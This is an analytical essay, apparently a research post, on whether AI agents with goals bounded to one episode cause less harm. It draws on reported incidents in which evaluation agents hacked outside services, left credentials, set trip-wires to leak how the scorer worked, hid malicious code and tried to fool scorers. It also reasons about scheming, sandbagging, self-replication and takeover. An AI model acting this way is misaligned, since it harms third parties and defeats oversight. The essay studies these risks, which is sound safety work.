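The zeros in the last row are limited evidence because five models shared 44 runs, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in 28% of its runs would have about a 5% chance of completing nine without an incident (0.72 to the power of 9 is 0.052). The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, because some agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left, which can raise the incident rate in later runs.

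These figures also count unauthorised actions, whether or not they had lasting effects. A failed attempt to guess a password is included, though it leaves almost nothing behind except a line in a log. An agent that stayed within its instructions but left a server running for a year would not appear in the table.

Anthropic's figures have the opposite problem, because the denominator is far too large. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or one in every 69 million transcripts. But a huge number of those transcripts involved an agent with no internet access, no hacking task and no reason to look for a way around anything. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so it could have missed notes that an agent left for others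 on an internal server, like the first ones in OpenAI's Artifactory.

All the hacking tests ran without the filters that companies put on their products. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so similar attacks should be rarer in ordinary use. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no such filters attacked real targets. But filters built to recognise hacking are not designed to stop a forgotten login, an endless script or a reset email account, so these could be just as common in a finished product as in the tests.

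The published cases are also not a systematic survey. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and its first search missed one of the four incidents. Organisations that have never searched their records would have nothing to disclose even if incidents had occurred. METR (2026), the evaluation group that investigated OpenAI's agents, reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. More results like this, published with the number of runs and the access each agent had, would make it possible to estimate how often such incidents happen.

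## How to tell a bounded goal from a plan for afterwards

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 published the login to its GitHub account, and later agents used it. An agent with plans for the following week might have done the same, but so might one that had only learned to share whatever it made. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simpler case of this ambiguity. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. An agent that wanted the coin would have behaved the same way until someone moved the coin.

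Something an agent leaves behind after an episode can have four explanations. It may have helped the agent reach an episode-bounded goal, it may serve the agent's own beyond-episode goal, the agent may have left it for other agents, or the agent may have left it out of a habit from training. Caring about what happens to other agents after the episode ends is strictly also a beyond-episode goal, but it leads to different predictions because it gives the agent a reason to act only if other agents can benefit.

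### Four tests

| Origin | Pays a cost now for an effect after T? | Protects or renews the leftover? | Tidies up when tidying is free? | Hides it from people who can act only later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode-bounded goal | No | Only while it can affect the goal | Could go either way | No |
| Beyond-episode goal of its own | Yes, if the later gain is large enough | Yes, while it is useful | Keeps what it can use | Yes, if they might remove it |
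| Concern for other agents | Yes, if others can use the result | Yes, or hands it over | Keeps what helps them | Perhaps, but not from the other agents |
| Trained habit | If it did so in training, whoever benefits | Only if it learned to | If it learned to | Only if it learned to |

The clearest sign that an agent cares about something after T is that it accepts a lower chance of finishing its task in order to affect what happens later. Suppose the data agent could use two minutes to extend the life of its administrator account from one day to one year. The extension doesn't help with the merge, and the lost time slightly lowers the chance of finishing. An agent with an episode-bounded goal that understood this would never do it. But declining doesn't show that an agent's goal is bounded, because the agent may have no use for that account or may be waiting for a better opportunity.

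Protection is harder to interpret. An agent that needs a web service to be running when the scorer checks it may set up a script to restart it, and the script may go on restarting it for months. Protection against something that can happen only after T, such as a password change due next month, would be better evidence of a plan for afterwards.

If cleaning up neither helps nor hinders an agent's goal within the episode, an agent with a bounded goal has no preference about doing it, so whether it cleans up can't rule out such a goal. What the agent chooses to keep is more informative. If a data agent deleted all its temporary files but repeatedly kept the one account that would let it back in, indifference would be a poor explanation.

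An agent with a bounded goal may have good reason to deceive the scorer, or a guard who could stop the run, but not an auditor who arrives a week later. To test for a longer plan, a developer could ask the agent to list everything it created and credibly promise that nobody will read the list until the grade is final. Agents forget things, so one missing item would prove little. If the missing items were mostly the ones that gave access, that would suggest a plan for after the episode.

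### Scripts that reported after the agent had stopped

OpenAI's July agents ran something close to the cost test on themselves. They were trying to find out how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. On 9 July, agent 49903 came up with a way around this. Before submitting, an agent could set up a script, which Wijk and colleagues call a trip-wire, to watch the file that held the flag and send details to the message board when the scorer read it.

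The script would run between the agent's last action and T, so a script that tampered with the scorer could still have raised the agent's score. A script that only reported could not raise the score, but it could lower it if a fault interrupted the grading. An agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to take that risk.

Some agents took it anyway. One reasoned that it wouldn't see the result after it exited, but that setting the script would help its peers and be altruistic. Another concluded that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool", and decided to add the script.

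Agents often set off the early trip-wires by reading their own flag files, and some apologised to the board for the false alarms. The real scorer set off a few trip-wires on 9 July, but these showed only that something had read the file. The agent that had taken over PHASEONE10841's research then put others in charge of the project and told them to recruit agents that were close to the end of their budgets. Early on 11 July, one recruit's script reported the beginning of the exact command that ran the scorer. Later agents used this to target their own scripts more precisely.

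A pattern search found 351 trip-wire messages on the board, but Wijk and colleagues expect most of them to be false positives. The text of a message doesn't show whether the scorer or the agent set off the script. It is therefore unknown how many agents knowingly took a risk to inform others, but the number is probably much smaller than 351.

Agent 49903, which invented the trip-wire, decided against using one. It had prepared a script for a more ambitious version that might also have helped it pass. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the script would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, so it deleted the script. This cleanup also protected the agent's own task, which the script threatened if left in place. On the cost test, 49903 behaved as an agent with an episode-bounded goal would.

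### Agents that gave up their own chances

Other experiments were riskier for the agents that ran them. To find out whether Artifactory would supply a substitute target, an agent had to bring down its own target program. If the substitute didn't load, the agent couldn't get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. One agent had permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to go ahead.

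Another agent, 53927, agreed to try to force its container to reset. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. During tests of ways to fake command output, seven agents stopped within five minutes. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators didn't confirm that the tests had caused the seven agents to stop.

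Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. The agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the flag the board had worked out, because they believed the scorer would find it in their transcripts and disqualify them. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned anyway, so it would lose nothing by running the experiment and could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise. It isn't clear whether it ran the experiment.

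A little arithmetic shows how much such a choice reveals. Let p be an agent's chance of success if it carries on with its task, and q its chance if it runs the experiment. Let b be the number of extra successes it expects the experiment to bring other agents, and w the weight it gives to each one compared with its own. It runs the experiment when

w × b > p − q

Suppose b is 10. An agent that puts its own chance at 1% and expects to lose all of it will volunteer if w is above 0.001. An agent in 49903's position has a net loss of about 0.15 (a 20% risk minus a 5% benefit), so it will volunteer only if w is above 0.015. An agent with w at 0.005 would sacrifice itself in the first case and protect its own task in the second. The sacrifices and 49903's refusal could therefore both come from the same slight concern for others.

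If p is exactly zero, even an agent with w at zero has nothing to lose, so a request from another agent may be enough to decide what it does. These agents were wrong about p, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the flag they believed had disqualified them. Some of them may therefore have given up a reward they could have had by submitting it. But their motives depended on what they believed, so the size of any actual loss doesn't measure their altruism.

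### Rival readings of the sacrifices

Hopelessness explains much of the behavior. Recruiters looked for agents with small budgets and argued that those agents had little left to lose. An agent called EARLY[big] is harder to explain this way because it had a very large budget. It worried about forfeiting its chance, but others urged it on, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent was also poisoned. Hopelessness explains the trip-wires less well, because some of the agents that set them seem to have expected to pass.

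OpenAI favours the explanation that agents learned to collaborate in training tasks where they had permission to work together, and that this behaviour carried over. Agents on the board often treated one another's messages as instructions. One agent had recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. KAM1196A likewise reasoned at first that it should obey the collective, which sounds more like following orders than weighing benefits.

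This explanation needs an extra step to account for sacrifice. Training would reinforce reading other agents' notes and asking them for help, because both can raise an agent's own reward. Answering a question would bring a reward only if the other agent returned the favour before the episode ended. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a forum post, suggests that cooperative training can teach agents to give up some of their own reward if the group gains more. If a team shares one reward, helping a teammate can raise the helper's own reward within the episode. The same habit becomes a sacrifice when each agent has a separate score, as in ExploitGym.

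The remaining possibility is that the goal extends to other agents. Sharing was the norm on the board. Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades and noticed no agents that took help while leaving the shared work to others. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz saw agents try to stop other bots from being deleted, without being told to and even when this conflicted with their task. So concern for other agents, or something that looks like it, can appear without an unbeatable test. Even so, the extent of it surprised Alex Mallen, a Redwood Research safety researcher who took no part in the investigation and who told Gizmodo that he wouldn't have expected it a year earlier.

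Hopelessness and trained cooperation together could explain most of the sacrifices without a strong concern for others. The trip-wires are better evidence of some concern for others, though a cooperative habit could produce them too. Neither the sacrifices nor the trip-wires suggest that the agents had plans of their own for after the episode, because the agents that took the risks had arranged no way to benefit later.

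Researchers could separate these readings by offering agents a trip-wire and varying whether the agents could still pass, whether anyone else could read the result, and whether another agent had asked for it. An agent that volunteers because it has no hope of passing should stop once it can pass. An agent that cares about others should stop when nobody can read the result, while one acting from habit might continue. If 30% of agents set the trip-wire when others could read the result and 10% did when nobody could, about 30 runs per condition would be enough to show the difference, by the same two-standard-error rule used for the data agent.

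### Protection and secrecy in July

The agents did protect some of what they left behind. They guarded substitute images and saved their notes on the board in case their containers reset. Most of this could help them before their runs ended. The agreement to keep images in place even if one agent exited goes further, since an agent that has exited has no more use for an image. That agreement is consistent with concern for teammates, but also with a simple exchange in which each agent gained a backup.

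The evidence on secrecy suggests that the agents were not following long-term plans. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They also tried to alter their transcripts, and every stated reason the investigators saw was about fooling the scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. The board would also have been a poor place to hide a plan, because it was a list of folder names that any staff member with Artifactory access could have read.

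A few agents, however, hid what they were doing or considered doing so. One submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the description "Draft: CI diagnostics". Another considered keeping a method off the board until it had finished using it, partly in case the service fixed the flaw. Both had a reason to avoid discovery while they were still working, so a bounded goal could explain their behavior.

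The agents didn't report what was happening either. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did. Failing to report is weaker evidence than hiding. One of these agents decided that reporting wasn't its task, and another thought it had no way to report.

No published evidence covers agents that tidy up when they have nothing to gain from it within the episode. Agents that deleted logs in their containers hoped this might help them pass, so they had a motive within the episode.

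### Motives in the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, when recruitment peaked. The taggers marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as trying to get shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as helping peers. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags closely. The tags describe motives for joining the attack, so they don't explain why other agents set trip-wires.

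An agent could have several tags, and the average was more than three. Since 97 and 89 add up to 186, at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both the scorer and solutions tags. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on learning about the scorer, but this overlap makes the two published accounts differ less than they seem to. When Wijk and colleagues had each agent's main motive classified, about 60% were classed as interested in the scorer and about 30% as searching for solutions or transcripts.

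OpenAI's account helps reconcile the two by describing agents that had found the right flag days earlier but still attacked Hugging Face because they thought the scorer would require more. Whichever motive came first, both were about raising a score within the episode. Helping peers was a minority motive for joining the attack, and at least 18 of the 21 agents tagged with it were also interested in the scorer.

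OpenAI also found that some agents lost track of their own tasks and began to collect access and information for the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. A goal can therefore change during a run, so a test at the start might give a different result from one at the end.

### How far to trust stated reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Without these notes, a script meant to inform others might look the same as a failed attempt to cheat. In the July notes, agents wrote about cheating with unusual frankness and seemed to assume that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning. A search found no agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer.

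But a frank note can still be incomplete. A model may act out of habit and then write a reason that sounds suitable. Models learn from human writing, in which people who help others often call it altruism, so the word alone doesn't show that concern for others caused the action. A model can also act against its own notes, as when Mythos 5 called publishing its package "NOT okay" and later published it.

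The way the published accounts were produced from the transcripts adds more uncertainty. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others, including the one about altruism. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out most of the examples, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its description of the malicious code with the innocent title didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. A second GPT-5.6 Sol agent then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

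An agent's stated reasoning is most useful when it predicts what the agent will do in a new situation. If an agent writes that it is leaving a script behind for its peers, researchers can rerun the task without any peers and see whether the agent still leaves the script.

### Two routes to a goal beyond the episode

Carlsmith describes two ways training on bounded episodes could still produce a goal that extends beyond the episode. The goal could arise on its own or because it helps the model do well in training.

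On the first route, the model picks up a goal with no time limit. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and may still have that goal after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default, and that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain moment may take extra work. A model may also measure time in words or steps, so a limit it learned in training might not match a calendar date.

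PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to an agent with the same task, which would fit a goal of having the task solved by anyone. The trip-wires would take a broader goal to explain, because they helped agents with different tasks.

The main argument against this route is that training doesn't reward effects after the episode and penalises a model that gives up reward to pursue them. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing to the world to ask for a solution within the next century. It would score badly, and training would push it away from that behaviour. Developers can also test for the problem, for example by offering a model that collects gold coins a chance to give up some coins now for more after the episode, and train against accepting.

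This test works best before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins forever might refuse the trade to avoid being modified, and would then pass the test even though its goal is not bounded.

On the second route, the longer goal arises because it improves the model's performance in training. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, and this sometimes lowers its reward. Training could raise the reward by replacing the curiosity with a better goal, or by extending the curiosity far into the future, so that the model seeks high reward now in order to survive training and explore later.

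Carlsmith doubts that training could easily produce the second change, because training adjusts a model in tiny steps, each of which has to improve its performance. Caring about the next hour instead of the next half-hour might not be enough to make a model plan for what happens after training. He compares this to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting a few connections in his brain. But he doesn't rule it out, since people's intuitions about what small steps can achieve are often wrong.

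### Reward in one episode or in many

Reward-seekers can develop goals that extend beyond the episode especially easily. A beyond-episode reward-seeker differs from an on-episode one only in also pursuing reward in other episodes, perhaps for every copy of the same model. A small change in what the model counts as "itself" could therefore turn one into the other.

There are reasons to expect the wider version. People usually write about a model as a single character with one name, and developers often train it to behave like one. A model that learned to see itself this way might count reward for any copy as its own. If episodes never affect one another, counting reward this way wouldn't lower the model's reward in training, so training would do little to remove the habit.

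When episodes do interact, pursuing reward beyond the current episode can reduce the reward within it. For example, if developers separately reward a model for confessing that it cheated, a model with the wider goal may stay silent to keep the cheating method available for later copies, and so lose the reward for confessing. Leaving hints for future runs also takes time and may bring a penalty. Such opportunities are common in training, so a beyond-episode reward-seeker would often reveal itself unless it learned not to act on them. Learning this could give it an advantage later, because it would be more likely to pass developers' checks.

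On-episode reward-seekers seem more likely in the near future, because training favours them directly and a wider goal is hard to hide consistently, but the margin isn't large. OpenAI's research model learned to share data between runs during training, so contact between episodes doesn't always discourage cooperation. Models may also pick up wider goals after training from notes that other copies leave.

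Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to expose reward-seekers. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container. An on-episode reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, because its goal doesn't depend on whether the developers use it afterwards. A model with plans for later should behave well. However, the model may not believe the offer, and training against bad results may only teach it to be more suspicious. Such training might also produce what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker, a model that gives up reward if this helps it stay in use.

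Asking a model to monitor another copy of itself would give different information. An on-episode reward-seeker should report the copy's misbehaviour if reporting earns a reward, because it doesn't care what happens to the copy. A model that wants reward for all its copies might cover for it. The July agents' silence doesn't show which kind of model they were, because they had no reason to expect a reward for reporting.

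All of these tests depend on where the model thinks its episode ends. Redwood Research points out that a model might treat its whole deployment as one long episode. It could then work on something that won't earn reward for three weeks, protect that work, and hide it from next week's auditor, all to get reward within what it considers the current episode.

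## Whether a bounded goal limits the harm

If the tests have correctly shown a developer that an agent's goal covers nothing after T, the developer knows that the agent will never return to use the account it left behind. How much safer this makes the agent depends on what would have caused the harm.

### Three parts of the harm

The harm an agent causes has three parts:

total harm = harm during the episode + harm from leftovers + harm from later aims

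Harm during the episode, such as the loss of a deleted database, is complete by T. Harm from leftovers comes after T, when something the agent left behind gets in the way or somebody uses it. Harm from later aims comes from the agent's own plans for the time after T, whether it carries them out itself or relies on a later copy that shares its goal. If an agent plants a backdoor so that it can return next month, the damage it does on its return is harm from later aims, while any damage done by a thief who finds the same backdoor is harm from leftovers.

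An episode-bounded goal removes the third part, because an agent without later aims can't do harm in pursuit of them. It doesn't directly affect the other two, and it can indirectly reduce or increase them. An agent with plans for next month would choose leftovers that last and keep them hidden, so an agent without such plans should leave fewer of this worst kind. But a short horizon can also make an agent take bigger risks.

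The events of July 2026 belong mostly to the first two parts. Agents copied private code from Hugging Face during their own episodes, and a different model picked up the stolen signing key on 19 July. Some agents took risks to help others, but there was little sign that agents had plans of their own for later. Guaranteeing that every goal was bounded might therefore have prevented only a small part of the damage.

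### One account, two agents

Suppose two agents each leave the same administrator account in a company's database. One has a bounded goal. The other has a use for the account later, and a 10% chance of coming back to it before the company deletes it. Anyone who misuses the account causes $1 million of damage, and a second intruder adds nothing to that. Let q be the chance that somebody else uses the account, independently of what the agent does. The expected harm after T is then:

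bounded agent: q × $1 million

unbounded agent: (q + 0.1 − 0.1q) × $1 million

| Chance that somebody else uses the account (q) | Bounded agent | Unbounded agent | Share of the harm that the bound removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $100,900 | 99% |
| 1% | $10,000 | $109,000 | 91% |
| 10% | $100,000 | $190,000 | 47% |
| 50% | $500,000 | $550,000 | 9% |

An account on a machine that few people can reach might belong in the first row, and a password in a public code repository might belong in the last row. q could be even higher on a server that thousands of similar agents search for anything useful.

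These figures understate the bound's benefit if the agent's return would do more damage than a theft. A thief might only want customer records to sell, while an agent trying to take over the company's computers could do ten times as much damage. If the agent's return would cost $10 million, the third part alone comes to $1 million, more than the bounded agent's total in any row.

A bounded goal may not limit the harm if an unbounded agent would guard what it leaves behind. An agent that plans to return has a reason to keep other intruders out, for instance by not writing the password in a file. If that lowers q, the chance that another intruder gets in, from 50% to 5%, the unbounded agent's expected harm falls to $145,000, compared with $500,000 for a bounded agent that left the password exposed. A careless bounded agent can therefore leave a company worse off than a careful unbounded one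 whose own plans would do little damage.

### The case that the bound helps

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 analysis by Alex Mallen, compares two kinds of misaligned AI. A schemer behaves well in training to gain power later. A fitness-seeker wants something close to what training selects for, such as a high reward on the current episode, reinforcement of its current action, or its own deployment. The best-known type is the on-episode reward-seeker. Mallen considers fitness-seekers notably safer than schemers, and Carlsmith takes a similar view of reward-seekers. Their case depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

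If an on-episode reward-seeker is going to misbehave, it has to do so before the episode ends, whereas a schemer can behave well for a year while it waits for an opportunity. Carlsmith gives the example of a takeover that won't be feasible for at least six months. A reward-seeker with a shorter episode has no reason to help prepare for it, and would report other AIs' preparations if it had evidence of them and could earn reward by doing so.

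Having to act early also makes these agents easier to notice. Redwood Research expects developers to see brazen attempts to rescue failing tasks well before such agents become truly dangerous. That helps only if people act on what they see. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board in May and again in June but did not stop the tests. Mallen also suspects that misbehaviour may worsen so gradually that people get used to it.

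A bounded agent also has no reason to store resources for later. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only if they are far-sighted, with a discount factor γ close to 1. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method in which an agent optimises one step at a time, gives a more exact result. It says an agent has a control incentive over something if the agent could do better by controlling it directly. At step i, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from i to the final step, T. An agent trained with the paper's method has one over only the current state and rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the person who rates the step.

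That theorem covers a much shorter horizon than an episode, and indifference to later states doesn't make an agent tidy up.

The third premise is that nobody protects what a bounded agent leaves behind. Suppose a leftover has a 1 in 30 chance of being removed each day, so it lasts 30 days on average. If an agent with aims beyond T restores it nine times out of ten, the effective chance falls to 1 in 300 and the average lifetime rises to 300 days. A bounded agent does not restore anything after T. This difference matters when somebody is looking for leftovers or when they expire unless renewed. A password that never expires and that nobody checks lasts equally long whichever kind of agent created it. A bounded agent may also have set up a script that restores the leftover automatically.

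A bounded agent also has no reason to behave well merely to stay deployed. Carlsmith worries about "early undermining", in which a schemer still under human control weakens later safeguards. It might put security holes in an AI company's code, or produce safety research with flaws that would help a future takeover. It might also fail tests on purpose. In his example, developers ask a model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen, a result anyone can check. A reward-seeker will try its best because success brings reward, while a schemer might pretend it can't do the task.

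Carlsmith adds that fear of being caught may keep a schemer from ever trying any of this, which would make it look more like a reward-seeker. Mallen makes an exception for a fitness-seeker that wants to be deployed. It may hide its own misbehaviour, and that of other copies, to stay deployed.

The last premise is that a bounded agent has less to gain from power. If an agent already succeeds at 97% of its jobs and its goal covers only the current one, the most it can gain by any method is 0.03 of a reward. An agent whose goal covers its next 1,000 jobs could gain up to 30, and would accept a much larger one-time loss to do so. Developers may also be able to satisfy a bounded agent's goal almost completely with very few resources, by writing a high number in a database.

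Even agents with unbounded goals may have less reason to seek power than this debate assumes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading arguments that agents with many different goals would seek power and concludes that none establishes this strongly enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. If Thorstad is right, the third part of the harm was smaller to begin with, so removing it achieves less.

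### The case that it does not help enough

An agent can do some kinds of harm well before T, such as deleting the only copy of a database, publishing medical records or crashing a hospital's network. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* accepts that short horizons weaken the incentive to deceive people and gather resources, but notes that a system can still do a lot of harm in a short time, especially if it is very capable. A time limit that was safe for one model may therefore be too long for a faster one.

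A bounded goal was never meant to deal with harms like these. Passwords, permissions and backups limit them whatever the agent's goal is, so the bound can't replace those protections.

A bounded agent's finished work can also do harm later. Mallen thinks the biggest danger from fitness-seekers may be what he calls Potemkin work, which looks good wherever somebody checks it and is poor everywhere else. Suppose an AI company has agents do its safety research and relies on their unsound results when it builds the next model. The damage would come long after the agents' rewards are final. Making the agents clean up after themselves wouldn't help, because the harm comes from the work itself.

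Carlsmith sees an important difference between sabotage and work meant only to look good. He compares the showy work to software written to impress a supervisor who can't program, and sabotage to software written to embezzle money without the supervisor noticing. A weak supervisor may miss both, but the embezzler's program is designed to do damage, while the showy one does damage only where its faults happen to matter. An episode-bounded goal makes sabotage for later use less likely. It doesn't protect against showy work and may lead to more of it, because a reward-seeker gains nothing from quality that nobody will measure before the episode ends.

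People and other agents can use what a bounded agent leaves behind, and they may also use the agent itself. An agent that its developers can easily satisfy is also easy for an outsider to bribe. An attacker could offer it a high score in return for a password, or an AI with larger ambitions could promise to reward any agent that helps it. An agent that cares only about its reward for the current episode should ignore promises of anything it would receive after that reward is final. But Redwood Research speculates that fitness-seekers that care about what happens later may act like schemers if they expect future AIs to take over and reward those who helped.

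### Many short lives

A single bounded agent may have too little time for a large project, but a series of them can have enough. Suppose breaking into a well-defended network takes 200 hours of work and each agent runs for 10. If each agent leaves its notes and stolen credentials for the next to continue from, the twentieth gets in. OpenAI's agents worked roughly this way when one took over another's research.

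But the series continues only if each agent has a reason to do its share. An agent won't work on the 12th stage of a 20-stage project if it gains nothing from that stage before T. Redwood Research calls fitness-seekers selfish in this sense, since each copy wants reward only for itself. The series is most plausible when every agent wants the same thing for itself and each attempt makes the next one easier. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to know how the scorer worked, so they could help one another even though each had its own goal.

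Goals can also change along the way. A rare agent might develop an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and pass that goal on through shared notes or memory files. It only has to happen once. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per run, then over 100,000 independent runs the chance of at least one such agent is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

The rate is invented, and one ambitious agent may fail to persuade any others. But Mallen argues that long-term goals have an advantage in spreading, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to persuade other agents to adopt it. An agent that wants only its current reward has no reason to make other agents want their own rewards. A developer could therefore start with thousands of bounded agents and end up with some that have long-term goals, which would bring back the third part of the harm.

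Mallen is especially worried about an agent starting an extra copy of itself on the company's computers without permission. It might do so for a short-term reason, such as looking around without being monitored. The copy could then think for a long time with nobody watching, and the easiest way to keep its existence secret might be to undermine the company further. Mallen acknowledges that a copy that expects no reward has no obvious reason to help the agent that started it, or to do anything in particular.

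### Taking control before T

The most serious objection to relying on the bound is that an agent might seize control within the episode to secure its reward. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published on Cold Takes, gives the fullest version of the argument. Cotra imagines a company that trains a powerful model on human feedback, takes only obvious safety precautions, and then runs a huge number of copies to do research. The copies soon work so fast that people can't follow what they are doing.

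An agent that controlled its own rewards could always give itself the maximum. People can't reward it that way, because an agent that always gets the maximum has nothing to learn from, and because people make mistakes. As copies of the agent become more capable, an attempt to seize control becomes more likely to succeed, and at some point it has a higher expected reward than doing what people ask.

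The agents would seize different things depending on what they count as reward. If reward is a number in a data centre, they could take the data centre, edit the number and keep people from changing it back. If reward is a number that certain people enter, they could take those people hostage. If reward is those people's good opinion, they could control everything those people see.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses a formal model to study an agent that people give a large reward when something in the world has gone well. The agent has to work out what the reward was for. It may conclude that the reward itself is the goal, and nothing it observes can prove otherwise, so it has a reason to interfere with how the reward is delivered. The paper raises concerns about the proposed remedies, including myopia. According to the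 University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that, given two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy.

A deadline weakens these arguments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that tampers with its reward and wants maximum reward "until the end of time". It needs electricity and spare parts forever, so it may try to control much of society to secure them. An agent whose reward becomes final at 3 pm needs electricity only until then, and if it can edit its score before the deadline, it has no reason to take control of a power station.

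The deadline also makes a takeover easier in one way, since the agent has to keep control for only a few minutes. The effects may last longer. Suppose an agent locks the staff out of a data centre by deleting their accounts and starting a program that blocks new ones. After the deadline, keeping the staff out no longer serves the agent's goal, but they still can't get back in.

If people can change a reward later, the episode becomes longer in the incentivized sense. Suppose a company lowers rewards whenever it discovers cheating within two months, and retrains the model on the corrected rewards. Outcomes during those two months now affect training, so the episode lasts two months longer. An agent that previously had no reason to care what happened after 3 pm now has a reason to hide its cheating for the rest of that period. The Cold Takes essay predicts that punishing failed attempts at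 control would mainly teach a model to avoid anything that people could discover in time to punish. Similarly, penalizing an agent when people later find something it left behind discourages it from leaving things behind, but also encourages it to hide them.

OpenAI's July agents tried to influence how the scorer would grade them and gained control of several computer systems along the way, which is a small version of what Cotra describes. But the agents were after a flag or a passing grade, and there is no sign that they wanted to run the company. Redwood Research shares some of the scepticism about whether such a modest goal could lead an agent to take over the world. Mallen still expects this to become a serious risk once agents are capable enough, because they may trust their own control more than they trust unpredictable people during a chaotic period.

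### From 0.99 to 0.999

An agent is never quite certain of success, so it can always try to raise its chance, say from 0.99 to 0.999 and then to 0.9999. Some people conclude that even a modest, bounded goal leads to extreme measures. Assessing this over-securing argument requires numbers.

Let p be the agent's chance of success by ordinary means and s its chance if a drastic step works. The step backfires with probability b, which leaves the agent with a chance f. It also costs k, measured in units of the reward. The agent takes the step if

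(1 − b)s + bf − k > p

or, after rearranging, if

b < (s − p − k)/(s − f)

Suppose taking the step doesn't itself reduce the agent's reward. The step raises the agent's chance of success to 0.999 if it works, and gets the agent shut down with no reward if it backfires.

| Chance by ordinary means | Gain if the step works | Highest risk of backfiring the agent would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 99% |
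| 0.50 | 0.499 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.099 | 9.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.9% |

So an agent at 0.99 would seize control of a data centre only if the attempt had less than about a 0.9% chance of failing. If the time and effort involved also reduced the reward by 0.005, the limit would fall to 0.4%. Roughly, the agent seizes control only if that is less likely to fail than simply doing the job, assuming that the attempt takes no time or effort, guarantees the reward if it works, and forfeits it if it fails.

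A takeover is unlikely to meet that condition, but a spare server easily can. Starting a second server takes the agent almost no effort, and the agent loses nothing if the server fails. An agent with a 0.99 probability of success would start one, and might also make a backup account and a script that restarts everything. Over-securing therefore explains ordinary leftovers well, especially the durable ones, but it doesn't explain well why an agent that is almost sure to succeed would attack its developers.

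A mild penalty for failure makes more steps worthwhile to the agent. If a step that backfires only lowers the agent's chance of success to 0.90, because somebody notices the extra account and deletes it, the agent at 0.99 will accept a 9% risk of backfiring. Companies that respond gently to small violations will see more of them than companies that end the task.

Greater ability doesn't settle whether a takeover is the agent's better option. A more capable agent is less likely to botch a takeover, but it is also less likely to fail at its job. If the risk of a takeover backfiring falls from 10% to 1% while the risk of failing at the job falls from 1% to 0.1%, the agent still does better by doing the job. A takeover becomes attractive if people remain the main source of failure. For example, if they grade good work badly one time in five, the agent's chance of succeeding by doing the job stays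 at about 80% however skilled it becomes, while the risk of a takeover backfiring keeps falling.

An agent with almost no chance of succeeding by ordinary means (the top row of the table) will accept nearly any risk, even if it wants only one reward and stops caring at T. OpenAI's agents with unsolvable tasks were in this position, and so was Anthropic's research model after its target had shut down. These cases suggest that hopeless tasks are a more immediate danger than agents trying to raise a 0.99 chance of success (the bottom row).

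### What longer episodes change

If an agent seeks power only when doing so helps it achieve its goal by time T, then whether it seeks power depends on how large T is. A commenter on the online essay *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* makes this point, saying that T is currently too small for power-seeking to be worthwhile and asking whether it will grow.

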